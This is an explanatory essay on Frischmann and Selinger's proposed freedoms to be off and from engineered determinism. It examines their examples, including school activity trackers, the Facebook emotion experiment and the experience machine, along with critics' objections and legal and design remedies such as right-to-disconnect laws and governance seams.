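# Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger on the freedom to be off and freedom from engineered determinism

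## What are the two freedoms, and what are they meant to protect against?

The freedom to be off and freedom from engineered determinism are two political ideals for a world full of networked "smart" technology. Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger proposed them in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (Cambridge University Press, April 2018). Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, and Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, fear that phones, trackers, platforms and sensor-filled buildings are making people easier to predict and eventually easier to program. The freedom to be off would protect people from programming and control by others, and it includes a real chance to disconnect. Freedom from engineered determinism would protect people's ability to form their own intentions and act on them.

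The project began with a 2014 working paper, *Human-Focused Turing Tests*, in which Frischmann applied the Turing test to people. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine might count as thinking if a questioner who read its typed answers could not tell it from a person. Frischmann wanted a way to judge "nudges" (small changes to the setting of a choice that steer people without forbidding anything) and other attempts to engineer behaviour. He then turned to the freedom to be off in a law journal article, *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off* (Frischmann, 2016), which described the engineering of humans as a constitutional problem that legal scholars had largely missed. He told two true stories, about the engineering of emotions and of children's preferences, and added fictional sequels to explore where further steps might lead. In the book, he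 and Selinger paired the freedom to be off with freedom from engineered determinism.

### Techno-social engineering

Frischmann and Selinger use "techno-social engineering" to mean processes in which technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. The term is broad enough to include language, television and the clock, and they regard such engineering as a constant of human history. For the clock, they quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's complaint that people stopped eating when they felt hungry and began to eat when the hands reached certain marks on the dial.

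If every tool shapes its user, as this wide definition implies, nobody has ever been free of techno-social engineering, and a demand to escape it altogether makes no sense. Frischmann and Selinger therefore focus on a narrower target, the change in its scale. Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", studied factory work in minute detail and redesigned the tasks for efficiency, which left workers little to decide. Frischmann and Selinger argue that one reason Taylorism didn't spread to the rest of life was a shortage of data about it. Networked devices now supply that data. A smart techno-social system collects data about people and acts on them or their surroundings automatically, and it can do so at home, at school and in the car.

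Frischmann and Selinger give small, everyday examples. A shopper sees an advertisement for the same jacket on site after site until their willpower wears down. Someone clicks a "like" button instead of composing a reply.

### The techno-social dilemma

Frischmann and Selinger think the threat to free will arises from choices that, like these two examples, don't look threatening. They call this humanity's techno-social dilemma and model it on the tragedy of the commons, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's story of herders who share a pasture. Each herder gains the whole benefit of an extra sheep but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding sheep until they ruin the pasture they need, although nobody chose that outcome. Similarly, a parent who installs a tracking app, a school that takes a grant for wearable sensors and a customer who leaves a default setting alone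 may each have good reasons. Together, such decisions can still create a world of constant monitoring and steering that nobody involved would have chosen.

Frischmann and Selinger point out that, unlike herders on the pasture, people often cannot tell whether others are imposing the problem on them or they are doing it to themselves. They refuse to treat users as innocent victims. A second difference makes their case harder to prove. Anyone can see when a pasture has been grazed bare, but people who have grown used to tracking may have lost the standard by which they would once have called it a loss, so their contentment is poor evidence of whether they have lost anything.

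The behavioural economist Richard Thaler dismisses slippery-slope arguments like this one as slope-mongering. He says anyone can discredit a proposal by inventing awful things that will follow it, so people should judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a slippery-slope argument can be good if it specifies plausible mechanisms for the slide. Their example is satellite navigation. Drivers accepted location tracking because it helped them find their way. Tracking on phones then seemed ordinary, and apps that show friends one another's whereabouts probably met far less resistance than they would have if they had come first. This mechanism is believable, but the example shows only that acceptance spreads from one use to the next. Separate evidence is needed to show that people's capacity to decide for themselves shrinks along the way.

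### Two definitions and a moving line

The book's introduction defines the freedom to be off as freedom from "programming, conditioning, and control engineered by others", and freedom from engineered determinism as "freedom of will and practical agency". Frischmann and Selinger take free will to be a person's situated capability to reflect on and determine their own beliefs, preferences, values and intentions, not an escape from the laws of physics. The capability is situated in the sense that, on their view, people can have more or less of it depending on the surroundings in which they live.

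Frischmann and Selinger use "engineered determinism" in two ways. They introduce it as the hubristic belief that a society with enough data and enough confidence in its tools can build a perfectly optimized world. Elsewhere it means the condition people would be in if the builders succeeded. *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2020) describes fully predictable and programmable people who perform their lives rather than live them. Frischmann and Selinger concede that human beings will in all likelihood never be programmable machines, but argue that partial losses can still take away much of what matters. This makes engineered determinism a matter of degree, and the claim becomes harder to refute because examples of stubborn and unpredictable people no longer count against it.

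In the 2020 chapter, Frischmann and Selinger hold that each of the two freedoms involves both negative and positive liberty. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defined negative liberty as the absence of obstacles and interference, and positive liberty as the possibility of taking control of one's own life. An employee whose boss has no rule against switching off the work phone has the negative liberty to be off. But if promotions go to the colleagues who answer at midnight, the employee lacks the positive liberty, because switching off is no longer a workable way to run one's life. Freedom from engineered determinism also has both parts. People need others not to interfere with how their wants form, and they also need practice in weighing and revising those wants, which non-interference alone does not supply.

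The boundary between the two freedoms differs from text to text. In *Utopia?*, a 2016 essay for a UCLA conference, Frischmann and Selinger used "be off" loosely, by their own description, to mean freedom from all techno-social engineering that leads to an over-optimized world. In the book they divided this into two ideals. In the 2020 chapter they defined "off" as "not always on", but in the closing paragraph they merged it again with freedom from techno-social engineering in general. In a 2026 keynote, Frischmann placed engineered determinism under the freedom to be off. "Off" therefore has a narrow sense, which concerns disconnecting, and a broad sense, which also covers the will. The two school cases that open the book are easier to follow with both senses in mind.

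### A watch and a journal

One of the authors heard about the activity watch from a delighted first-grader, who thought he had won something. A letter from the school district followed. The district had a $1.5 million grant for physical education and was choosing pupils at random to wear watches that recorded their daily activity, with a recommended goal of 60 minutes. The children were to wear them for nine days, from January 13 to 21. The district's supervisor asked that they keep the watches on, even to sleep or shower, and explained that the watches had no buttons to push. The letter contained nothing about opting out.

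The device literally had no off switch. Participation was the default, and a parent who wanted to opt out had to disappoint a proud child and then raise the matter with school officials. The author wrote to the superintendent and called the scheme a child surveillance program. The phrase startled people who had seen only an exercise scheme, but very little changed, and most people seemed to think that better disclosure and informed consent would fix everything.

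The author disagreed. Consent forms would not address what Frischmann and Selinger find most harmful, which is that the program teaches children to regard round-the-clock monitoring as normal, even as a prize. This complaint goes beyond the freedom to be off and concerns how preferences are formed. It is also the part of their argument with the least evidence. Nine days is a short time, and they have no data showing that such a watch makes a child more tolerant of surveillance later. They say the parallel claim about college students requires empirical testing, though they think it a stretch to expect young children to resist as adults might. They also do not want schools to reject the watches outright.

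The college students were at Oral Roberts University, which drew press attention in 2016 because it required them to buy and wear Fitbits for physical education. The device counted their steps and tracked whether they met a weekly requirement of 150 minutes of elevated heart rate, which together made up as much as 20 percent of the grade. Students had previously logged their exercise on paper. The university had consent forms, clear policies and a right to opt out. A representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, saw no privacy problem so long as the device did not gather location data. On this view, the Fitbit made it easier to collect the same information as before.

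Frischmann and Selinger think the effort of keeping an exercise journal by hand had value. A student who has jogged for 21 minutes must decide whether to write 21, round down to 20 or claim 30. That decision takes some honesty, some thought about how instructors and classmates will read the entry, and some reflection on the run itself. A Fitbit records the time automatically, so the student has nothing to decide. A university that grades exercise has good reason to want accurate figures, and Frischmann and Selinger accept that journals invite fudging, but they regard the temptation as part of exercising judgment. Their suggested remedy would still keep the figures accurate by letting the device collect the numbers, while students write about what the numbers reveal and leave out.

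"Determinism" is a strong word for the effect of a step counter. The student still chooses whether to run, and the university would set a target with either tool. But the student loses a regular occasion for reflection, and Frischmann and Selinger link such occasions to free will. The case therefore illustrates a move towards engineered determinism more than engineered determinism itself. It also helps distinguish the two freedoms. Oral Roberts went a good way towards satisfying the freedom to be off in the narrow sense by providing an opt-out and consent forms, but the objection about lost judgment still applies.

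### The two-step test

Frischmann and Selinger propose a techno-social engineering test to distinguish harmful engineering from the harmless kind. The first step is to observe, by experiment or thought experiment, whether people in a given setting behave so much like simple machines that such a machine could replace them without significant loss. A simple machine follows its program and is fully predictable. If people do behave that way, a metaphorical yellow light comes on, and the second step is to evaluate whether the engineering in that setting is harming them. The light turns red if it is and green if it isn't.

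The evaluation is necessary because a person can resemble a machine without being harmed. Suppose someone answers a stream of calculations so quickly and accurately that an observer takes them for a computer. The yellow light comes on, but the person just has an unusual talent for arithmetic.

Rationality is a harder case. People regularly depart from the economist's model of rational choice, partly because they notice context that a simple machine would not process. Suppose an office were designed so well that its workers always chose as the model prescribes. The employer would call that success, but Frischmann and Selinger ask whether the workers have gained or lost a capability, and whether the effect lasts after they go home. People may act like machines only in a particular setting, as they do when they click "I agree" under an online contract, or the setting may have changed them permanently.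 Even if the change is permanent, Frischmann and Selinger don't reach a verdict, since better decisions might serve the workers' own interests.

Frischmann and Selinger illustrate their test for common sense with a woman called Alice, who falls asleep in a taxi and wakes to find that the driver has left her in the wrong place. In the past, she would have read the street signs, sized up the passers-by and asked one of them for help. Today she orders another car on her phone. Frischmann and Selinger argue that people build common sense by solving shared everyday problems, so if technology solves those problems, people will develop less of it. They also print a good reply from a reviewer of the manuscript, who said that GPS lets her take long highway trips she would otherwise avoid, and that she may develop a different kind of common sense on them.

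Some of the book's examples also show the limits of the observation step. At the Loebner competition, an annual staging of the Turing test, judges three times mistook a Shakespeare enthusiast named Cynthia Clay for a computer, in at least one case because the judge thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare. That error came from the judge's expectations and had no bearing on whether Clay was thinking. Causes are also hard to isolate. A *New York Times* writer took an American Express call-centre worker for a machine, possibly because of a rigid script or because English was the worker's second language. A researcher would have to compare the same people inside and outside the setting before blaming it. Frischmann and Selinger have not formally run even the online-contract version. The evaluation step requires people to ask whether a change is harmful but gives them no moral standard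 for answering, so they must supply their own values.

These problems are worst in the versions of the test that Frischmann and Selinger propose for free will, which aim to find settings where people no longer determine their own beliefs and intentions. Their discussion of Ash, an android in the television series *Black Mirror* that imitates a woman's dead partner, suggests what that would look like. Ash can predict what the dead man would have done, or ask the woman's permission to try something else, but it cannot come to want anything on its own. A person reduced to that state would be the clearest possible finding, but an observer sees only behaviour, and a person may do the same thing from a considered choice or from a preference that somebody else installed. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss people who hand their navigation over to a device. They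 say that a proper test is probably impossible without knowing, or at least inferring, what the user is thinking. They offer a pragmatic wager, rather than a proof, on whether free will exists.

### The Facebook experiment

Influence can also be too slight to notice in a single person. Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and users who saw fewer negative posts shifted the other way. The effects were as small as d = 0.001, a difference between group averages of a thousandth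 of a standard deviation, which takes an enormous sample to detect.

This is very weak evidence that a company can program people's feelings. The researchers counted words for a week, and word counts are a rough guide to emotion. The users also didn't behave like simple machines, since an observer who knew what had appeared in someone's feed could predict almost nothing about what that person would write.

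Frischmann and Selinger are concerned that anyone has the power to run such experiments at all. They assess a medium by its scale, the scope of its content, its influence and its "architectural extension", meaning how far it reaches into the places where people live. In this experiment the influence was tiny, but the scale and reach were vast. Facebook did not tell users what it was doing and relied for consent on the general data policy they had accepted when they joined. Such a company can also keep experimenting, dropping what fails and keeping what works, so a weak effect in one experiment does not mean later effects will be weak.

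That point about power is fair, and it would hold whatever the effect size. It supports the freedom to be off more than freedom from engineered determinism, because people cannot switch off a manipulation they do not know about, however small its effect. To show that people are losing control of their own beliefs and feelings, Frischmann and Selinger would need evidence of effects that are large or that build up over time, and the Facebook experiment found neither.

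## Why protect free will if people could be happy without it?

Even if better evidence showed that smart systems steer people, someone could object that engineers have no free will to take away if nature already determines everything people think and do. In *Determinism*, the philosopher Geert Keil describes determinism as the doctrine that the laws of nature and the starting conditions fix all of world history, so that only one future is physically possible at any moment. On this view, neither someone who buys a jacket after a month of targeted advertising nor someone who buys it after a month of careful thought could have done otherwise.

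### Natural determinism and the wager

Frischmann and Selinger call this natural determinism and treat engineered determinism as a separate problem. This makes sense because natural determinism, if true, is true everywhere, and no law or design could change it. Engineered determinism would come from environments that companies or governments build for their own purposes. It could be stronger in one office than in the next, and people could refuse to build it. It also depends on prediction, because a company that wants to program its customers has to know how they will respond. Natural determinism could be true even if no one could predict what a person will do next.

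None of this shows that people have free will for engineers to damage, so Frischmann and Selinger make a bet. They propose that people live and structure society as if free will exists and matters, because civilization and ordinary ideas of moral responsibility depend so heavily on it. Only very strong proof that everything is determined would change their minds.

They compare the bet to Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Sublation Magazine's *A Pascalean Wager Against Scientific Determinism* explains that Pascal considered two choices, to believe or not, and two possibilities, that God exists or does not. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists, so belief is the better bet even for someone who cannot tell whether God exists.

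The same grid works for free will. If free will exists, a society that protects it keeps something precious that it might otherwise lose. If free will doesn't exist, that society has given up some convenience for nothing. But Pascal's bet offers an infinite prize, which outweighs any finite sacrifice, and Frischmann and Selinger's doesn't. Their bet is good only if the possible loss of free will is worse than whatever people give up to protect it, which might include a lot of happiness.

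Critics also complain that wagers of this kind put comfort ahead of truth. Why Evolution Is True's *More squabbling about free will in Quillette* (2019) objects to a similar argument by the writer William Edwards, who held that people should believe in free will whether or not it is real, because society would be better for it. The complaint applies less to Frischmann and Selinger, because their wager is about how to live and what to build. People can act on it without believing in free will, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn. But acting as if free will exists could also do harm, because a society that does so might punish people more harshly on the ground that they deserve it. Sceptics about free will think nobody deserves punishment in that sense.

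### Desires about desires

Frischmann and Selinger also discuss Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher who in 1971 explained free will in terms of the structure of a person's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as check a phone at dinner, and a second-order desire is a desire about a desire, such as the wish not to want to check it. Frankfurt thought the capacity for second-order desires sets persons apart from other creatures, many of which have only first-order desires. As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, he held that people can be responsible for an action even if they had no alternative, as long as it came from their own will in the right way.

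This fits Frischmann and Selinger's definition of free will as a capability to reflect on and determine one's own preferences. A diner who dislikes their urge to check the phone is reflecting on a preference, and if they give in anyway, they have failed to determine that preference.

But Frankfurt's account has trouble with the case that worries Frischmann and Selinger most. They write in the book's introduction that people are "being conditioned to want to obey". Suppose a system gives the diner both the urge to check the phone and wholehearted approval of that urge. The two levels of desire now agree, so the diner seems free on Frankfurt's account, although somebody else arranged both. *No Freedom* makes a similar point with a man called Colton, who tackles someone because hypnosis gave him an overwhelming desire to do so. Colton does what he decided to do, but he isn't free, because he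 did not control the desire.

The natural fix is to ask where a desire came from. Many philosophers of autonomy require that a person's values could survive the right kind of critical reflection, and some add conditions on the person's surroundings. Frischmann and Selinger lean towards conditions on surroundings when they call free will a "situated" capability. But nobody chooses their first desires, so a test that disqualified every desire with an outside source would disqualify everyone's desires. Frischmann and Selinger need a way to distinguish upbringing from programming, and Frankfurt doesn't supply one.

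Frischmann and Selinger list autonomy and free will as related but distinct capabilities. Their call for freedom of will "and practical agency" suggests that an autonomous life needs both. Free will concerns how people form their intentions, and practical agency concerns whether they can act on them. The employee who wants to switch off the work phone, but would lose promotions by doing so, has free will without much practical agency.

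The wager matters to people who think determinism would rule out free will and who don't know whether determinism is true. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2025), in *Reader's Digest*, points out that philosophers ask first whether determinism is compatible with freedom, and that many of them think it is. These compatibilists have no reason to bet against natural determinism, because they think people can be free even if it is true. They can object to engineered determinism directly, by arguing that it damages the capacities that make people free. Frischmann and Selinger's own definition of free will fits their view, since a capability that grows or shrinks with its surroundings could exist under strict physical laws. For a compatibilist, the wager adds at most a reason for caution when nobody can tell whether a given technology is weakening people's capacity to decide.

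### Nozick's experience machine

The wager leaves open how much happiness free will is worth. Frischmann and Selinger approach that question through a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. Nozick imagined a machine that could convincingly simulate any life a person wanted, such as that of a great novelist or a saint, and guarantee a lifetime of bliss. He asked whether people would plug in.

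Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good from the inside. A strict hedonist should plug into the experience machine at once. Nozick thought this would be a mistake, and if he was right, something other than happiness matters to how well a life goes. Frischmann and Selinger suggest several possibilities, since accomplishments on the machine would be hollow, relationships would be fake, and some human abilities would waste away. They especially emphasize free will. Anyone who plugs in accepts engineered determinism, knowing that any later feeling of choice will be an illusion.

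Frischmann and Selinger say that most people would refuse to plug in, citing Adam Kolber's *Mental Statism and the Experience Machine* (1994) and Dan Weijers's *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine* (2014). They give no sample sizes or percentages, and they note a dispute over whether surveys can test such thought experiments. Counting refusals would also be a poor way to learn why people refused. Some might worry about a power cut, or about what the unplugged could do to them.

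Critics suggest that people may instead refuse the machine because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what they already have. The economist Richard Layard and the philosopher Joseph Mendola object that the machine is so unrealistic and unfamiliar that people's reactions to it prove little. Frischmann and Selinger answer that simulated worlds are no longer so strange, and that a possible bias is a reason to think harder about the case rather than dismiss it.

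Frischmann and Selinger then remove the machine's offer of extra happiness by supposing that Jane's life on it would be identical, as she experiences it, to her life off it. A hedonist must say that both lives are equally good for Jane, so she should be willing to let a coin flip decide. They suspect that most people would not flip the coin, and conclude that people value free will, or at least the illusion of it, and would bet on keeping it.

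This version removes the suspicion that people refuse because bliss sounds too good to be true, but it makes status quo bias a more plausible explanation. If the two lives feel the same, even a slight attachment to the present is enough to make Jane keep the coin in her pocket. Her refusal also doesn't show that she values free will in particular, because she may care just as much that her friends are real. The philosopher Roger Crisp accepts that most people will recoil from calling the two lives equally good. He suggests that their belief in the value of accomplishment may be a kind of collective bad faith inherited from distant ancestors. Frischmann and Selinger reply only that "perhaps he has it backwards".

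Finally, Frischmann and Selinger reverse the case by supposing that people learn they are already on a machine and may leave it for a real life that would feel identical. If people valued reality above all, they should leave. Frischmann and Selinger think most would stay, and they concede that others read this as evidence of bias. They instead argue that people would stay because they would not really believe that they were on a machine, and would go on betting that their present life is free.

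That is possible, but status quo bias predicts both results with one assumption, that people off the machine stay off and people on it stay on. Frischmann and Selinger have to add that the people on it reject the premise of the question. Surveys could help separate the explanations by asking people to choose for a stranger with no present life to protect, or by checking whether those who stayed believed they were on a machine. Without such results, the reversed case doesn't support their account over status quo bias.

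### A machine for everyone

In Nozick's thought experiment, each person chooses whether to plug into the machine, and those who decline can go on living in the ordinary world. Frischmann and Selinger remove that choice. Their Experience Machine n.0 is a smart environment that covers the whole Earth and gives every human being maximum happiness at minimal social cost. They ask whether someone with the power to build such a world should do it, which would mean deciding for other people, including those not yet born.

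Frischmann and Selinger imagine that large companies, or possibly governments, would connect smart environments to one another over a few decades. A system that minimizes costs would count among them the effort people spend on finding their way, learning, making decisions and getting along with others, so it would take over these tasks. It would also shape tastes, since people are easier to please if they want what is easy to supply. In *Utopia?*, they had already suggested that the cheapest way to please people would be to keep their expectations very low.

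A hedonist can fairly object to this last step, because "maximum happiness at minimal cost" combines two goals that can conflict. If people with low expectations are less happy than they could be, the system has saved money but failed to maximize happiness. If they are already as happy as possible, a hedonist has no reason to mind their low expectations. Frischmann and Selinger allow that the machine might instead produce a world of happy sages with refined pleasures. Their objection would still apply, because a system would have determined in advance what made the sages happy.

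They suspect that few people, on reflection, would build the machine, since building it amounts to forcing everyone to plug in. But they admit in a footnote that the choice would be much harder if the only alternative were the world exactly as it is. The machine might then take away real free will but give billions of people longer and happier lives. They avoid this difficulty by pointing out that people can build better worlds than either. That is sensible advice, but it means the thought experiment shows only that nobody should make the trade while a better option exists, not that free will outweighs a very large gain in happiness.

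### From pluralism to the two freedoms

Frischmann and Selinger base their case against building the machine on pluralism, the view that people can reasonably hold different ideas of a good life. Some people put pleasure first, while others care more about faith, achievement or family. They argue that a society committed to pluralism must build a world in which people can pursue these different lives. The Experience Machine n.0 imposes one idea of a good life on everybody, and they compare it to an authoritarian government with a mandatory state religion. They conclude that people need both a real chance to be off and surroundings that leave them room to decide what they want.

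The argument is strongest for the freedom to be off, because people who disagree about the good life need a way to opt out of arrangements based on someone else's idea of it. A pluralist can accept a committed hedonist's choice to plug into Nozick's experience machine and still object if the hedonist plugs other people in.

Pluralism alone does not justify freedom from engineered determinism. A sufficiently advanced machine could program people into every way of life, making some monks and others gamblers, without any of them having chosen how to live. To object to that world, Frischmann and Selinger must hold that choosing has value apart from the variety and happiness it produces. They do hold this, but they assume it from the start rather than derive it from pluralism.

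Frischmann and Selinger say little about religion beyond the comparison with a state church, which is odd in a defence of different ideas of the good life. Many religious traditions teach that a contented life can still miss its purpose. If those traditions weaken, a society may have fewer shared reasons to reject easy happiness.

### Peter Singer's answer

Frischmann and Selinger asked Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher known for his work on animal suffering, about the Experience Machine n.0. He replied that he was enough of a hedonist to see democracy as a means, not an end. He said he would value optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, above democracy if it were really achievable. Their scenario is narrower, since it promises happiness only to humans.

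Frischmann and Selinger take Singer's answer seriously, given how much misery the world contains. They reply that the machine would violate the liberal democratic ideal of letting people choose their own ends, and that commitment to this ideal has proved the best way for diverse people to live together and learn how to live well. But Singer had already granted that democracy may be better than any other system of government so far. Its past success is no reason to reject a machine that is stipulated to do better. To answer him, they must say that people's freedom to set their own ends matters even when it makes them less happy. He does not accept that premise, and neither side has an argument that would persuade the other.

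They would do better to challenge the stipulation that everyone would be happy. No real company or government could show in advance that its system would make everyone happy forever, and people who could not leave would have no way to correct a mistake. A hedonist has good reason to care about that, but the argument would lose its force if the system's builders stopped making mistakes.

### Preferences with a history

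Another objection is that past generations shaped today's preferences too. People who recoil from the machine learned to value free will from parents, schools and laws, so their resistance is also a product of techno-social engineering. Frischmann and Selinger agree, and describe free will as one of the "fundamental blessings" that each generation inherits, a phrase from an 1838 speech by Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln spoke of a duty to pass on a legacy of law, liberty and equality. Frischmann and Selinger argue that a generation that enjoyed such an inheritance but failed to pass it on would enrich itself by depriving its descendants.

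Frischmann and Selinger recognize, when they mention slavery, that inheriting a value is not enough to justify it. They say the objection neither undermines the inquiry nor makes it easier, which is true but incomplete. If an engineered origin does not discredit a love of free will, it does not discredit the contentment of people raised inside the machine either. Frischmann and Selinger need a difference between the two, and their account of humanity suggests one they could develop further. People who inherit the capacity to reflect can use it to question everything else they inherited, including the value of reflection, while the machine's residents would receive their contentment without that capacity.

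Frischmann and Selinger accuse the machine's builders of paternalism, but they also say that majority support would not justify building it. They give two reasons. The first is that preferences depend on the environment that formed them. The economist Amartya Sen argued this about very poor people who adapt to their condition and feel happy in it. Their happiness does not excuse society for leaving them, or their children, in poverty. The second is that deferring to people's choices makes sense only if those people have free will, and people who have free will would wrong future generations by denying them the same.

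This is a good argument against a majority that wants to bind its descendants. It is much weaker against an adult who hands over only their own decisions, because that person takes free will from nobody else. Frischmann and Selinger also treat public opinion unevenly. They count the expected refusal to plug in as a sign that people value free will, yet they would discount a majority in favour of the machine because conditioning might have produced it. They could defend this if they had an independent way to tell which preferences the environment had distorted. Without one, somebody has to decide whose wishes count, and a government with that power would also threaten pluralism.

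### Who builds it, and for whom

The Experience Machine n.0 has no particular owner. Frischmann and Selinger write that they don't want to blame any master planner, and they suggest that people could slide into such a world gradually. In *Humanity's Halting Problem*, a review of the book, Adam Riggio (2018) argues that the image of a slippery slope conceals the most important facts, which are that companies choose to build these systems and that readers have the capacity to resist. He says the image runs separate actions together and makes the ground itself seem responsible for the fall.

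Riggio prefers to speak of a path of least resistance. People naturally avoid needless effort, and technology companies make money by offering tools that reduce it. His example is the self-driving car. It spares the commuter from driving, but an employer can then fill the journey with video meetings, so the employer gets the saved time.

The criticism is partly unfair, since the book names Amazon, Facebook and others and describes how they profit. It is fairer as a criticism of the thought experiment, where the builders' only aim is everyone's happiness. Real builders have other aims, which give a hedonist as much reason to object as a defender of free will has. A company that runs such a system for profit will make people happy only as long as doing so is profitable.

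Riggio has a similar complaint about online contracts. He says the book describes well how people click "I agree" without reading, but does not explain why anyone still thinks such an agreement is binding. Political philosophers since John Locke have treated agreement as a source of legitimate authority, and companies rely on that authority even when users know nothing of the terms. He also thinks Frischmann and Selinger give their most radical remedies only a few pages, even though ending data mining would effectively outlaw the business models of Facebook and Google.

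## Which laws and designs would secure these freedoms?

Frischmann thinks an off switch, which the school district's activity watch lacked, is not enough on its own to secure the freedom to be off. In Scientific American's *There's Nothing Wrong with Being a Luddite*, he points out that many people depend on Facebook to keep up with relatives, organize events and deal with co-workers. They can delete their accounts at any time, but someone who leaves while everyone else stays loses those contacts. Whether people can be off depends on what their employers, schools and friends expect of them. Frischmann therefore argues that societies must engineer this freedom into the environment, which he admits is ironic.

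He has little faith in apps that count screen time, since a person who manages a phone with an app is still using the phone. He prefers to rely on other people. His family charges its phones in the living room at night, and the rule is easier to keep because everyone follows it.

Frischmann (2026), in *Brett Frischmann Addresses Silicon Flatirons 2026 Flagship Conference*, a keynote to telecommunications specialists, argued that the rich already choose when and by whom they are watched, and can send their children to schools without screens. He gave no figures. If he is right, his side has a problem, because a law that merely permits people to be off will mostly help those who already can be.

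### Going without, in order to learn

Frischmann also wants people to switch off so that they can learn from doing so. He borrows the idea of "epistemological Luddism" from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who proposed in 1977 that people dismantle or withdraw from a technology to find out how it affects them. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines, but Winner's version doesn't require destroying anything. A driver might stop using satellite navigation for a month, notice which skills have faded, and then decide whether to go back to it.

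People can grow too used to a technology to judge it, and a month without it gives them a comparison. Frischmann cites Michael Lachney and Taylor Dotson, who write that people on a "digital detox" get over their withdrawal before they begin to see how much their devices had shaped their everyday lives.

A person who gives up a technology alone cannot easily tell what life would be like if nobody used it. Someone without a phone will find it hard to meet friends who arrange everything by phone, but in a town where nobody had one, friends would agree on a time in advance. A school or office that switched off together would learn more about life without the technology, and its members would be less inconvenienced.

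### The right to disconnect

Some governments already have laws about being off, though only for employees. Since 2017, French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate over after-hours contact, or write their own policy if the talks fail. Ontario requires employers with 25 or more employees to have a written policy but lets them decide what to put in it. Australia goes further by letting employees refuse to read or answer messages outside working hours unless the refusal is unreasonable, which depends on such things as the reason for the contact, the employee's role and pay, and their family circumstances. This right took effect in August 2024, and in August 2025 for small businesses.

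The Australian law would help an employee who wants to switch off the work phone, although colleagues who answer at midnight may still seem keener when promotions are decided. All three laws cover far less than the freedom to be off. They do nothing for a pupil with a tracker, a customer with a smart television, or an employee who spends the evening on a platform that tracks every click. They also let employers monitor people throughout the working day.

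### Gaps between systems

In the book's last chapter, Frischmann and Selinger take up "semantic discontinuity", the law professor Julie Cohen's term for gaps that lawmakers and engineers deliberately leave between systems that collect and interpret information. If a gym, an employer and an insurer pool their records, a missed workout might raise someone's premium, and that person would start exercising to please the insurer. If the records stay separate, the person can quit the gym or try something new without consequences elsewhere. Such gaps mainly serve freedom from engineered determinism, because they keep the wider environment underdetermined.

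An air gap is the most complete kind of gap. Security engineers use the term for a computer with no network connection, so that data leave it only if somebody carries them out. A heating system built this way could still warm the house, but a distant company couldn't adjust it or use it to watch the occupants. People would have the freedom to be off without giving up the heating. But the same separation that hides a workout from an insurer could hide an allergy from a hospital, so somebody has to decide which systems should connect.

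*Governance Seams* (Frischmann and Ohm, 2023) develops this part of the programme. It defines a governance seam as a socially constructed boundary that uses friction to make governance possible. Its simplest example is anonymous grading. The registrar gives each student a number, the professor marks the numbered papers, and only the registrar can match scores to names. This is slower than handing the papers straight to the professor, but it gives students a reason to trust the grades. Similarly, in a 2002 settlement with several state attorneys general, the advertising company DoubleClick promised to keep the tracking data it gathered for each client separate. An auditor could then check whether the company had mixed the data.

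The walls and door of a house are also seams. They keep most outsiders from seeing in, and even police with a warrant must normally knock. A smart speaker can send information out through those walls while the occupants still rely on them for privacy.

Whoever controls a seam gains power, and that is often not the individual. Website owners decide how to use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that let people in and keep automated programs out. Twitter has cut off outside apps that became popular through its programming interface. A seam protects the two freedoms only if the people on its weaker side have some say over what crosses it.

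Network neutrality is the best-known seam in the book. It stops the owner of a broadband network from favouring or slowing traffic based on who sends it or what they are doing. The owner can see much of this traffic, and the rule prevents it from using that knowledge to steer its customers. This serves the freedom to be off in the broad sense, as a limit on control by others. In his keynote, Frischmann said that network neutrality "kind of worked", since broadband companies are not the main villains of today's internet. This is thin evidence, because broadband companies have behaved tolerably for years without the strongest federal rules in the United States. Those rules lasted only from 2015 to 2018, and an appeals court struck down their replacement in January 2025. The rules also never applied to social media platforms, which do most of the steering that worries him.

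For people who can't wait for a law, the chapter draws on Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's *Obfuscation* (2015), which recommends hiding real data among false or ambiguous data. For instance, a browser extension can send random searches so that a search company has trouble telling which ones the user meant. Obfuscation serves both freedoms because it lets people stay connected while making them harder to profile and predict. But it leaves the work to individuals, and a company with enough data may learn to filter out the noise.

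### How one click trains people

Frischmann and Selinger work out their approach most fully for online contracts. A click on "I agree" can bind a person as firmly as a signature on a mortgage. But the person can only accept the terms or do without the service, so reading them would be a waste of time. Frischmann and Selinger accept that clicking at once is rational, but they object to an environment that repeatedly makes it rational not to think.

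The training works by repetition. Each time a user clicks to dismiss the box, they get the app they wanted, and usually nothing bad follows. The law professor Margaret Jane Radin observes that people who have accepted standard terms many times without harm will keep accepting them. The same button has spread from websites to phones and televisions. A smart television's terms may cover a microphone in the living room, but a buyer who gives up on the privacy policy after seeing "1/50" at the bottom of the screen will accept them as quickly as a recipe site's.

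Frischmann and Selinger assume for the sake of argument that all the contract terms are fair. Their complaint differs from ordinary consumer protection because the harm they have in mind is the habit of clicking through contracts. Their case therefore depends on its least tested claim, that this habit conditions people to be less thoughtful elsewhere. Web designers certainly try to reduce "interaction cost", the effort of reading, scrolling and clicking, but Frischmann and Selinger found few published studies of contract screens and relied partly on informal conversations with designers. They describe the conditioning as "postulated" and have no data showing that it happens.

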